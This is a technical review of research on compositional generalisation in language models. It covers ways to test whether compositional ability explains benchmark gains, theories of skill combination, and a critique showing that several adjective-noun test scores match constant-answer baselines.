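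Even if Aizawa's standard is too strict, his warning applies to language models. Supposing that training gave a model exactly the rules it needs for new combinations doesn't by itself explain its success on them, because the supposition was chosen to imply that success. It becomes an explanation if there is independent evidence that the model has those rules, or a reason why training would produce them.

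Symons and Calvo (2013), in *Systematicity*, brought this demand back to the discussion of neural networks. According to Dhar and Søgaard, Symons and Calvo argue that a network might happen to become compositional, but that this would not explain why its behaviour is systematic or make it a suitable model of the mind. Dhar and Søgaard's second condition requires that performance be explained too.

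A network can therefore pass every test of compositional behaviour without our knowing why training made it compositional, when the same training from a different random start might not have. Knowing why would help predict whether the next model will be compositional, but it would not explain a benchmark score. To explain the score, we would need to know whether the network's compositional ability contributes to its success at anything besides those tests.

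### Four grades of evidence

Evidence that compositional ability contributes to performance comes in roughly four grades.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The two rise together | That performance rose in these models without any rise in compositional ability | Chance, or a common cause |
| One predicts the other in new models | That the pattern was a coincidence in the models first studied | A common cause |
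| The gain passes through compositional ability (mediation) | That the whole gain came by other routes | Hidden causes that distort the estimate |
| Changing compositional ability alone changes performance | That the link is due only to a common cause | Whether a particular past gain came about this way |

Dhar and Søgaard's evidence is of the weakest kind: compositional generalisation and task performance both rise with scaling. They were suitably cautious, writing that this "could indicate" that compositional strategies explain the improvement in performance.

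Compositional ability and task performance can rise together because of a common cause, even if the ability doesn't explain the performance. For example, if larger models both remember more facts and compose better, then models that compose better would also tend to score higher on a benchmark that tests only recall of facts.

| Parameters | Compositional test | Fact benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 40 | 50 |
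| 10 billion | 50 | 58 |
| 100 billion | 60 | 66 |

The two scores correlate perfectly, although composing contributes nothing to benchmark performance. The pattern also holds for new models. If a trillion-parameter model scores 70 on the compositional test, a researcher can correctly predict that it will score 74 on the benchmark. But if special training raised the 10-billion-parameter model's compositional score from 50 to 60 and changed nothing else, its benchmark score would stay at 58 instead of rising to 66.

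Comparing models of the same size would reveal the mistake in this example. It would not remove every common cause, because models of the same size can differ in training data quality, and better data may improve both scores. Causation can also run the other way, since getting better at following instructions may by itself raise a model's compositional score.

### Measuring how much of a gain passes through composing

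Mediation analysis divides a gain between the different routes that produced it. Suppose a change in training raises a benchmark score from 60 to 75 and also improves compositional ability. If the same change would have raised the score only to 70 with compositional ability held at its old level, mediation analysis attributes 5 of the 15 points to the improvement in compositional ability.

| Training | Compositional ability | Benchmark score |
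|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 60 |
| New | Old | 70 |
| New | New | 75 |

The whole gain is then

75 − 60 = (70 − 60) + (75 − 70) = 10 + 5.

Compositional ability explains five points of the fifteen-point gain, or a third. The other ten points came from other improvements, such as better knowledge or fewer errors on single steps.

The difficulty is the score of 70, which belongs to a model that may never have existed. Researchers can try to build it, for instance by making the same change to training but leaving out the examples that teach the model to combine skills. More often they have to estimate it. If the change raised the compositional score by 20 points, and each of those points adds 0.25 to the benchmark score when everything else is equal, the contribution of composing is

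20 × 0.25 = 5.

Everything else is rarely equal. Suppose researchers got the figure of 0.25 by comparing models with different training data, and better data improves both scores. The true effect of one extra point on the compositional score might be only 0.1. Composing would then contribute 2 points and the other routes 13, but the analysis would still give 5 and 10. Mediation analysis therefore depends on having measured or controlled all the important common causes.

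The size of the share can also depend on which comparison researchers make. Suppose that giving the original model the improved compositional ability, without the rest of the new training, would have raised its score only from 60 to 62. The improved ability would then add 2 points without the other improvements and 5 points with them, perhaps because combining steps is of little use to a model that gets the steps themselves wrong. Both numbers are correct, but they measure the ability's contribution under different conditions, so researchers should state which one they are reporting.

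A route can also lower the score. If instruction tuning makes a model less compositional but raises its benchmark score by 15 points, the model might have gained 18 points by other routes and lost 3 by composing worse. Compositional ability would not explain the gain, but restoring it would raise the score further. Dhar and Søgaard similarly suggest that reduced compositionality may be one source of the errors that instruction tuning sometimes introduces.

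### Changing compositional ability alone

An intervention is a stronger test of cause and effect because the researchers decide which models become more compositional. Suppose they give one group of models extra training on new combinations of familiar skills, and a second group the same amount of training, in the same format, on each of those skills separately. If only the first group improves on a benchmark, and the groups remain equally good at the separate skills, better composition is the most likely reason.

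The researchers need the second group because extra practice of any kind might produce the improvement. They need the check on separate skills because training on combinations might make the models better at each step but no better at joining the steps. Longer examples could also teach a model to keep track of more information, so the researchers should match the length of the examples.

Researchers can also intervene on the processing inside a trained model. Millière and Buckner explain that finding information in a model's internal activity is only correlational evidence, since the model may not use it. They cite an experiment in which erasing information about whether a noun was singular or plural made the model worse at matching verbs to nouns. An equivalent experiment on composition would disrupt the intermediate result, such as the name of a film's director, and check whether the model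 still gets the director's birth year right. If accuracy falls, the researchers also need to check that they have not damaged something else, such as the model's ability to read the question.

A successful intervention shows that compositional ability can change a score, but not that it caused a particular past gain. Training a model in composition might raise its benchmark score by five points, while a newer commercial model might score higher on the same benchmark only because it recalls more facts. To attribute the newer model's gain to composition, researchers would also have to show that its compositional ability had improved.

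### The argument from composition to better scores

We can now set out the argument that compositional ability explains part of a performance gain, along with the kind of experiment that tests each premise.

1. A particular change to a model raised its score on a specified benchmark. Researchers test this by scoring versions with and without the change under the same conditions.
2. The same change improved the model's compositional ability. Researchers test this by giving both versions several compositional tests that are separate from the benchmark, and by checking that those tests measure what they should.
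3. The model composes when it does the benchmark tasks. Researchers test this by looking for intermediate results inside the model and disrupting them.
4. Better compositional ability raises the benchmark score when other abilities stay the same. Researchers test this with an intervention and a matched control group.
5. The gain would have been smaller if compositional ability had stayed at its old level. Researchers test this with a mediation analysis, or by building a version in which compositional ability does not improve.
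6. Therefore, compositional ability explains the part of the gain that would have been missing.

Each premise can be false while the others are true. If the model composes on every task but no better than it did before the change, the second premise is false, and composition explains the model's score but not why it rose. If the change improves both compositional ability and the benchmark score, but the model answers the benchmark questions from memory, the third premise is false.

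Even if the third premise is false, compositional ability could still matter by helping a model learn from less data during training, after which it might play no part when the model answers. For example, a model might first work out many products by the rules of multiplication and later just remember them. Its compositional ability would have contributed to its success without being how it now succeeds. An experiment on the finished model alone would miss this, so researchers would have to intervene during training.

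The fourth and fifth premises are the hardest to establish for the strongest models, because doing so requires new versions of a model that is very expensive to train. Researchers can test smaller models instead, but must then assume that composing contributes about as much in a large model as in a small one.

### Human thought and benchmark scores

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain why people who can think one thought can also think certain others. Compositional structure could explain either this pattern in people's abilities or a benchmark score without explaining the other.

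A pocket calculator works out (3 + 4) × 5 by applying a few operations in the right order, and this explains why it would get full marks on an arithmetic test. But it is a poor model of how people do arithmetic, because it doesn't get tired, forget to carry a digit or find large numbers harder. Conversely, a network might accurately reproduce people's mistakes on new combinations of words, and so be useful to psychologists, even if its compositional ability made no difference to its scores on medical or legal exams.

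The two questions also have different standards of success. Fodor and McLaughlin wanted a theory on which minds have to be systematic. But composition can explain one model's score if that model composes and would have scored lower otherwise, even if most networks with the same design would not compose. Millière and Buckner describe a similar division over whether a network should match the guaranteed competence of an ideal symbolic system or the behaviour of real people, who are sometimes unsystematic.

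The objection that a network merely implements a classical system also doesn't apply to this question. It matters in psychology because the network would then offer no new theory of the mind. But if researchers found that a language model had learned to store symbols and apply rules to them, and that it used those rules on a benchmark, they would have unusually good evidence that composition explains its score.

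Even if a model implemented a classical system for some tasks, much of its performance would remain unexplained. Chalmers makes this point about the mind by imagining two behaviourists, Fido and Pavlovian, who tell the first cognitive psychologists that any theory of the mind must account for conditioning, and that a theory which does so merely implements behaviourism. They mistakenly treat conditioning as the whole of the mind. Chalmers thinks Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same mistake about compositionality, which seems relatively unimportant for memory, categorisation and similarity judgements, and is only part of what people need to use language.

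## Theories in which models improve by combining skills

Several theories predict that language models improve with scale largely because they get better at combining what they know. A model that can combine skills benefits more from each new one. For example, if it knows ten writing techniques and can use any two together, an eleventh technique adds ten new pairs.

In the main rival account, a model improves by adding separate skills or memorised patterns, each useful by itself. The best-known version is the quanta model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. As *Position* (2025) explains, if some skills are common and others rare, learning them one at a time is enough to produce a smooth scaling law. A later version assumes that no problem needs more than one skill. Smooth improvement fits both accounts, so a theory based on combining skills has to predict something else to be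 distinguished from its rival.

### From lower loss to combinations of skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) derive how a model becomes more competent at combinations of skills as its prediction loss falls. They represent language as a graph that links each short text to every skill a reader needs to understand it. One example is Terry Winograd's sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To see that "they" means the councilmen, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, understand "because" and know something about demonstrations. Arora and Goyal assume that every text requires k skills, drawn at random from a very long list.

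The first step goes from loss to failures on texts. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data, the scaling law has the form

L = A + B / N^0.34 + C / D^0.28.

The term A is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because writers can continue a text in many ways. The rest is excess loss, and a tenfold increase in both N and D roughly halves it. Arora and Goyal then imagine adding multiple-choice questions to the texts, such as "Who feared violence?" They assume that a model's average loss on suitable questions closely tracks its excess loss. The model fails on a text if its loss on the text's questions is at least 1/2. If the average loss is δ, the share of texts it fails on, θ, is therefore at most 2δ. For example, a model with an average loss of 0.05 fails on no more than 10% of texts.

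The second step infers a model's competence at skills from its success on texts. Competence at a skill is the model's success rate on texts that need it. Suppose there are 100 skills and each text needs only one. A model that fails on 10% of texts might then have no competence in ten skills. But if each text needs eight random skills, a model with no competence in ten skills would fail on about 57% of texts, because that is the share that needs at least one of the ten. A model that fails on only 10% must therefore be reasonably competent at most skills, however its failures are distributed.

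The theorem makes this exact. At least a share 1 − α of the skills have no more than a share βθ of their texts among the failures, provided that

H(θ) + kθ [H(βα) − βα log(1/α) − (1 − βα) log(1/(1 − α))] < 0,

where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x). With eight skills per text and 10% of texts failed, for example, at least 80% of skills have a failure rate of about 31% or less.

The third step extends this to combinations of skills. If we join the texts in pairs, a model that fails on 10% of single texts may fail on at least one text in up to 20% of the pairs. Once scaling has halved its failure rate on single texts to 5%, it fails on at least one text in at most 10% of the pairs. Two texts with eight skills each have 16 skills in total, which form eight random pairs. The theorem now applies to pairs of skills instead of single skills, so the larger model has the same guarantee for pairs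 that the smaller one had for single skills. A hundredfold increase in scale extends the guarantee to groups of four skills, and a thousandfold increase extends it to groups of eight.

Arora and Goyal use this result to argue against memorisation. Suppose there are 10,000 skills, and a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at each of them separately. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens should then be good at most groups of eight. There are around 10³² such groups, so the training data can contain only a tiny fraction of them. A model that had only memorised those combinations would fail on nearly all the others.

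The result depends mainly on two assumptions, random mixing and the scaling law. Random mixing prevents the failures from being concentrated in a few skills or combinations. If real texts use skills in familiar clusters, the guarantee gives little assurance about unusual combinations, since it covers only texts like those in the training data. The scaling law is even more important, because it implies that loss decreases on texts the model has not seen. If most of those texts contain new combinations, the law already assumes success on new combinations. The theorem then shows how widely that success must spread, but the theory does not explain how training produces it.

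The argument also infers better combination from better performance. It shows that a model with a lower loss must get more combinations right, which supports the premise that scaling improves compositional ability, but it doesn't show that the loss fell because the model became better at combining skills. Because the argument doesn't define what combining skills involves, a model that reached the answers by a direct mechanism would count as equally competent.

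Later theories add structure to the graph. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), models acquire advanced skills from concepts and simpler skills, and the ability to combine skills appears abruptly once enough of them are connected. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) likewise arranges skills in levels, where each skill has prerequisites in the level below.

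### Skill-Mix

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) based a test on the argument about unseen combinations. They collected 101 language skills that have Wikipedia entries or listings, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each question, they drew k skills and one topic at random and asked a model to write a text on the topic that illustrated all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. They published only ten skills and ten topics, to make it harder to train models for the test.

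GPT-4 graded the texts, and the researchers checked samples. A text earned one point for each skill it used, and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. Each model had three attempts at each combination, and only the best counted. The table gives the percentage of combinations that got full marks. The strict version leaves out 17 common skills and gives no credit for a skill if the text names it.

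| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, strict version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 22 | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

To estimate how many of GPT-4's successes could have come from its training data, Yu and colleagues compared the number of combinations it got right with the number of texts that might contain them. If skills occur independently, the share of successes that the training data could account for is at most

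p_s^k × p_t × L / α_k,

where p_s and p_t are the average frequencies of a skill and a topic, L is the number of sentences in the data, and α_k is the share of combinations with full marks. They estimated these frequencies from RedPajama, an open dataset, because GPT-4's own training data is secret. In the strict version, the limit is about 58% for five skills (0.07 / 0.12) and about 1% for six (0.001 / 0.08). Nearly all of GPT-4's successes with six skills should therefore have been new combinations. With four skills the limit is above 100%, so it rules nothing out.

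This is good evidence that the models did not memorise whole combinations, but Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills. If certain skills tend to occur together, the training data contains more combinations of them than the formula predicts. The task also requires less combination than the number of skills suggests, because a model given six skills and five sentences can illustrate most of the skills in separate sentences.

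Differences in how well models perform individual skills could explain much of the difference between their scores. The published Skill-Mix results start at combinations of two skills, so they do not show how well each model performed a single skill. *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which used the public part of Skill-Mix, found that Llama 3.2 (3B) had low accuracy on two individual skills, modus ponens and statistical syllogism. A model that is weak at individual skills would do badly at combinations of them even if it had no difficulty combining skills.

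GPT-4's scores suggest some difficulty in combining skills. It earned 96% of the available skill points with two skills and 84% with six. If errors were independent, 96% accuracy on each skill would have led it to illustrate all six 78% of the time, and 84% accuracy would have led it to do so 35% of the time. It actually did so 29% of the time. The comparison is rough because the scores come from the best of three attempts and, under this scoring, a text earned no skill points if it failed on topic, sense or length.

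Skill-Mix results also give a reason to doubt that combining skills explains benchmark scores. Qwen-14B-Chat beat Llama 2 (70B) on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics, but did worse on Skill-Mix when asked to combine two or three skills. Yu and colleagues suspect that developers had trained some models on material resembling the popular benchmarks. If so, benchmark scores rose without a corresponding improvement in the ability to combine skills.

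### Combining skills in 2026

In *Toward Skill-Native LLMs*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Arora, studied a similar question in newer models. Their benchmark, Skill²-Bench, covers 558 skills in nine fields, including mathematics, coding and planning. Each task has two to ten steps, each step depends on earlier answers, and neighbouring steps come from different fields. For example, a model might have to solve an equation and then use the result to plan a schedule. The researchers compared accuracy on these tasks with accuracy on multi-step questions that used only one skill.

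| Model | One skill | Mixed skills | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7 | 76.3 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0 | 70.7 | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 68.2 | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.9 | 19.9 | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4 | 15.8 | 56% |

All 12 models did worse on average with mixed skills. The strongest lost a small part of their accuracy, while some of the weaker ones lost a third or more. According to He and colleagues, the most common failure was to keep using the previous step's skill when the next step needed a different one.

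On mixed tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4-mini by 56 points. Roughly 8 to 22 of those points came from combining skills better, and the rest from performing better on single skills. GPT-5.4-mini would have scored 8 points more if it had kept the same share of its single-skill accuracy as Gemini, and Gemini would have scored 22 points less if it had kept only as large a share as GPT-5.4-mini. The estimate for combining skills may be too low, because the single-skill questions also had several steps and may have required some combining.

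### Why a combined ability may appear late

Another theory predicts when an ability to combine skills should appear. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied diffusion models, a kind of image generator. Each picture showed a circle or a triangle, in red or blue, large or small, which gave eight combinations. They trained a model on large red circles and the three combinations that differed from them in one property, then asked it for the other four.

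The model learned the training combinations first. After about 20 passes through the data, it could produce blue in new combinations that differed from a training combination in one property. It took about 40 passes to produce small blue triangles, which differed in two.

Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. If these are 0.95, 0.1 and 0.95, the product is 0.09, but the average is 0.67. The score for small blue triangles stayed low while the model was still getting the colour wrong, then rose suddenly. The average rose much more smoothly.

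They describe the general pattern with a simple formula. Suppose a task requires n separate abilities, and at each step of training the model has a chance p of learning each one it lacks. If it learns them independently and never forgets them, the chance that it has all n after t steps is

P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

| Training steps, with p = 0.05 | Chance of having one ability | Chance of having all five |
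|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 11% |
| 40 | 87% | 50% |
| 80 | 98% | 92% |

The ability to combine skills appears later than the individual skills and then catches up with them. Part of this pattern comes from multiplying the success rates of the individual skills, as in any task where every step has to be right. But the theory also predicts that the model will succeed on combinations it has never seen, starting with those closest to the training data. The experiment confirmed both the success and its order, which an account based on memorised combinations does not predict.

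The formula is too simple even for this experiment, because it leaves out the further training the model needed to combine abilities it already had. The model could produce blue in combinations closer to its training examples long before it could make small triangles blue. In another experiment, several properties changed together in the training pictures, and the model drew triangles when asked for circles. Further training on the missing combinations generally failed to fix this.

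Okawa and colleagues found a partly similar order with photographs of faces, but they warn against applying their results directly to large models. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the same order in the pretraining of nine language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They tested saved versions of each model on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them. For example, one simple task turns "run" into "running", another puts a word in capitals, and the combined task turns "run" into "RUNNING".

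Combined tasks mostly appeared after their parts, and tasks appeared in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The quanta model does not predict that combinations will depend on their parts, because it usually treats skills as independent. However, a model that learned "run" to "RUNNING" as a separate pattern would probably also learn it late, since the pattern is rarer. Liu and colleagues did not remove the combinations from the training data, so their results do not rule this out. The similarity between models held when every task had the same fixed accuracy threshold, but not when the threshold was a share of each model's best score.

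### Theories that start from the data

A model might also learn to combine skills because its training data has a compositional structure. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (Hahn and Goyal, 2023) uses this idea to explain in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For example, a prompt might list several countries with their capitals and end with another country. If the training texts often apply one operation to many things, the simplest explanation of this prompt is that its writer was naming each country's capital, so an ideal predictor will continue with the last country's capital.

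They prove that the predictor's total expected errors, added up over prompts of increasing length, are at most a constant multiple of

R_n + D.

D is the length of the task's description in terms of the operations found in the data, and R_n is the extra length needed to describe n repetitions. If R_n stays small as the number of examples grows, the total stays limited and errors eventually disappear. More complex tasks need more examples. A second theorem shows that writing out intermediate steps helps because the predictor then has to identify only one operation at a time.

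Hahn and Goyal tested the theory on small transformers. They built an artificial world of 30 objects and 10 functions and generated several kinds of training text about it. Models trained on simple lists of inputs and outputs learned only to continue such lists. Models trained on text from a mixture of five simple statistical processes learned none of the test tasks. The largest models trained on text from short random programs, which combined functions, loops and variables, did better than chance on every group of tasks. In-context learning disappeared when the researchers removed either loops or new variables from the programs, so this success did not come only from the variety of the text.

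Two of the functions never appeared in the same program. On most tasks that needed both, accuracy hardly fell, as one would expect if the models were recombining what they had learned. But when a task applied one of these functions to the output of the other, even the largest model failed to give the answer directly, although the smallest succeeded when the prompt called for the intermediate result first. These results are strong evidence that compositional data can produce compositional generalisation, but the documents were far more repetitive than ordinary language, and the theorems concern an ideal predictor with unlimited data.

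Other researchers have used compositional data to study how quickly models learn. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) sets out the random hierarchy model, an artificial grammar in which randomly chosen rules expand each symbol into several lower-level symbols, layer by layer. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses this grammar to estimate how much data a network needs to learn a task with this structure.

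The newest theory in this line applies to real text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, argue that more data helps mainly by letting a model use words from further back. The link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β), and a model needs enough data to distinguish a weak link from chance. With P training tokens, it can use links up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty that longer contexts can still remove falls roughly as n^(−γ). Together these give

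excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

Researchers can estimate both exponents without fitting them to the learning curve. For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. At that rate, ten times more data should cut the excess loss by about 35%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. The learning curves of transformers trained on each dataset closely matched the predictions.

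Cagnetta and colleagues expect models that only count word sequences to learn more slowly, because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. Experiments with artificial grammars support this for shallow networks. But the formula needs only the two measured exponents and no longer assumes that language is compositional. A good fit therefore shows that models learn to use longer contexts efficiently, which they might do by composing or in some other way. The experiments also covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest models can use contexts of more than 100,000.

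## What scaling and instruction tuning do to compositional ability

If language models improve with scale by getting better at combining what they know, larger models should do better on tests of composition. Instruction tuning raises performance on many tasks, so it may improve composition too. Dhar and Søgaard tested both possibilities on twelve models from four families: Falcon, Llama 2, CodeLlama (Llama 2 with extra training on code) and Mistral. From each family they took a base model with 7 billion parameters, its instruction-tuned version, and a larger base model. The larger models had 13 billion parameters for Llama 2 and CodeLlama, and 40 billion or more for Falcon and Mistral.

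### Three tests with adjectives and nouns

All three tests concern how adding something to a noun affects its meaning. In ANTAILS, the model sees two sentences that differ by one adjective, such as "The runner set a record" and "The runner set a new record". It has to judge whether the first entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. In PLANE, the prompt states that a small elephant is an elephant and an animal, and the model has to judge whether it is a small animal.

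The third test, COMPCOMB, compares the model's internal representation of "coat" with those of "trenchcoat" and "turncoat", without asking the model any questions.

For ANTAILS and PLANE, Dhar and Søgaard obtained answers in two ways. They had the model choose between two written options, and they also compared the probabilities it gave to a statement that the entailment holds and a statement that it does not. These are the ANTAILS results for the written choice:

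| Family | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| CodeLlama | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Mistral | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

Every larger model scored higher than the base model in its family. Instruction tuning lowered the score in two families, raised it in one and made no difference in the fourth. With the probability method, all four larger models also scored higher than their base models, but no tuned model did.

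Size had a much greater effect on COMPCOMB. Based on the internal states after the last layer, the base models got 43% to 63% of the comparisons right, and the larger models got 95% to 100%. Instruction tuning also raised this score by 5 to 8 points in all four families. Dhar and Søgaard's conclusion that tuning does not reliably improve compositional behaviour therefore rests on the ANTAILS and PLANE results.

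### How much the scores can support

All four base models scored 0.50 on ANTAILS, the same as guessing, so the larger models improved from no measurable ability to a little. Mixtral, the larger Mistral model, may not have improved, since it scored 0.51 with a margin of 0.02.

The tuned Mistral model's score of 0.30 is also hard to interpret, because a model that lacked the ability would score about 0.50. The tuned model may have failed to give its answer in the expected form. With the probability method, which does not require the model to write anything, it scored 0.50, with a margin of 0.20. Dhar and Søgaard gave every model the same plain prompts to avoid disadvantaging the base models. This may have disadvantaged the tuned models instead, since developers usually train them to respond to requests in a particular format.

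PLANE has a different problem, which is clear from its design. *Testing Large Language Models on Compositionality and Inference with Phrase-Level Adjective-Noun Entailment* (Bertolini, Weeds and Weir, 2022), which introduced PLANE, divides adjectives into three classes and tests whether an adjective still applies when the noun is replaced with a more general one. This inference is valid for intersective adjectives such as "red" but not for subsective ones such as "small". The inference is also valid for intensional adjectives such as "fake", because a fake gun is still a fake weapon even though it is not a gun.

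The right answer on this test is therefore "yes" for two classes and "no" for the third. The table compares two models' scores on the written choice with those of a program that always gives the same answer.

| Adjective class | Right answer | Always "no" | Llama 2 (7B) | Always "yes" | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersective ("red") | Yes | 0 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Subsective ("small") | No | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.04 |
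| Intensional ("fake") | Yes | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Average of the classes | | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Llama 2 evidently almost always output "no" and Mixtral almost always output "yes", so neither result shows any understanding of how adjectives combine with nouns. Yet Mixtral's 0.67 looks like an improvement with size, because the smaller Mistral model averaged 0.48.

The larger model did worse in only one family, CodeLlama, and the explanation is similar. The average fell from 0.61 to 0.37, and the larger model scored 0.18, 0.90 and 0.03 on the three classes, which is close to always answering "no". Dhar and Søgaard suggested instead that scaling a model trained on code may not always help with compositional reasoning. None of the twelve models averaged more than 0.67 with either method, so none clearly beat a program that always answers "yes".

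Most of the models did worst on subsective adjectives, and Dhar and Søgaard point out that children are also slowest to learn these. A bias towards answering "yes" would produce the same pattern, because subsective adjectives are the only class for which "yes" is wrong. Bertolini and colleagues had already found this bias in older models. When the prompt contained two solved examples with the same answer, the models tended to repeat that answer.

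Dhar and Søgaard did not measure general performance, so their scores would answer only half of the question even if they were sound. Llama 2 gained ten points on ANTAILS with size and Mistral gained only one, but we cannot tell from the study whether Llama 2 also improved more than Mistral on other tasks that require composing.

### A follow-up with the opposite result

In March 2026, Dhar and colleagues published a similar experiment in which scaling usually made the scores worse. They kept Llama 2 and CodeLlama and replaced the other two families with Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2. They replaced ANTAILS with AddOne, an older dataset of the same kind. They also turned COMPCOMB into a question, asking the model whether "trenchcoat" or "turncoat" is closer in meaning to "coat".

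| Model | AddOne | PLANE | COMPCOMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 77.97 | 36.70 | 66.67 |
| Llama 2 (7B), tuned | 18.01 | 33.73 | 72.59 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 78.49 | 35.35 | 45.93 |
| CodeLlama (7B) | 78.49 | 33.33 | 95.56 |
| CodeLlama (7B), tuned | 75.36 | 42.67 | 71.11 |
| CodeLlama (13B) | 54.92 | 33.33 | 93.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 77.58 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B), tuned | 20.87 | 34.57 | 73.34 |
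| Qwen2.5-Coder (14B) | 12.62 | 38.14 | 71.11 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 78.49 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
| Gemma 2 (2B), tuned | 29.61 | 33.33 | 73.33 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 59.76 | 36.84 | 45.19 |

Across four model families and three tests, the larger model did worse than the base model in eight of twelve comparisons, better in three and the same in one. The counts were the same when instruction-tuned models were compared with base models. The largest change was on AddOne, where Qwen2.5-Coder's score fell from 77.58 at 7 billion parameters to 12.62 at 14 billion.

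Five of the PLANE scores in the table are exactly 33.33, and three of the AddOne scores are exactly 78.49. A model would get these scores by giving the same answer every time. Dhar and colleagues do not report this baseline, so the calculation below is original to this report.

The scores for AddOne and PLANE are weighted F1 scores. For each of the two possible answers, F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives that answer) and recall (how many of the items with that answer it finds):

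F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The weighted score is the average of the two F1 scores, weighted by how common each answer is. Suppose a share p of the items have the answer "no", and a model always says "no". Its precision for "no" is p and its recall is 1, so its F1 for "no" is 2p / (1 + p). Its F1 for "yes" is zero. The weighted score is then

p × 2p / (1 + p) = 2p² / (1 + p).

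PLANE's training and test sets contain equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items, so p is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 / 1.5, or 33.33%. Pavlick and Callison-Burch, who created AddOne, report in *Most babies are little and most problems are huge* that roughly 85% of the dataset's items are "no" and that the test set has 387 pairs. If 330 of those pairs are "no" items, a model that always answers "no" scores 78.49%. No other number of "no" items in the test set gives that score.

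Eight scores in the table therefore very probably come from models that gave the same answer to every item. No model beat the constant-answer baseline on AddOne. On PLANE, every score is below 50, the expected score for random guessing.

This also changes how to interpret Qwen's lower score on AddOne. A model that always answered "yes" would score 3.78. The smaller Qwen model scored close to what it would have got by always answering "no", and the larger one scored fairly close to 3.78. The larger model may be no worse at composition than the smaller one and may only have switched its usual answer.

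Compositional ability may even have improved. AddOne tests whether a sentence entails the same sentence with an adjective added. The answer is usually "no". For example, "He underwent an operation" does not entail "He underwent a successful operation". Dhar and colleagues describe the inference in the opposite direction, from "new record" to "record", where the answer is usually "yes". If their prompts followed that description but they scored the answers with AddOne's labels, a model that understood the question would get a very low score. The low scores of the larger Qwen model and three of the tuned models would then be a sign of competence.

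AddOne also depends heavily on knowledge of the world, whichever direction the question is asked in. Pavlick and Callison-Burch found that people infer "a little baby" from "a baby", because babies are little, but would not infer "little control" from "control". A model could improve on such items by learning more facts about the world, such as the typical size of babies.

### Information inside the models

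Dhar and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answers to AddOne and PLANE from the models' internal states at every fifth layer. The probes did better than chance in all the models, usually best in the middle layers. The models' own scores had varied widely, but size and instruction tuning made little difference to the probes' accuracy. For COMPCOMB, the researchers compared the words' representations directly, and the results were also above chance. They concluded that the models reliably encode compositional information but often fail to use it when they answer.

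Pavlick and Callison-Burch report that choosing each adjective's most common answer in the training data gets 92% of AddOne right. People agree with one another on 93%. A probe that only recognised the adjective could therefore do very well without showing whether the model had combined it with the noun. Dhar and colleagues caution that their probes do not show whether a model uses the information they detect.

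Performance on COMPCOMB depends heavily on the test method. In the 2024 study, the representations in Llama 2 (13B) were right in every comparison. When the follow-up asked the same model to choose in words, it got 45.93% right, slightly worse than guessing. The dataset is also small. The follow-up used only 45 groups of words, so CodeLlama's decline from 95.56% to 93.33% represents a single group.

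Neither experiment with adjectives is good evidence that scaling makes language models better or worse at composition. Showing this would require a test that models can't do well on by always giving the same answer, and researchers would need to know what the models had already seen in training.

### Scaling when the training data is under control

Researchers can meet both requirements by creating the tasks themselves. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained networks on some combinations of artificial components and tested them on others. Ordinary networks handled the new combinations when both the network and the range of training tasks were large enough.

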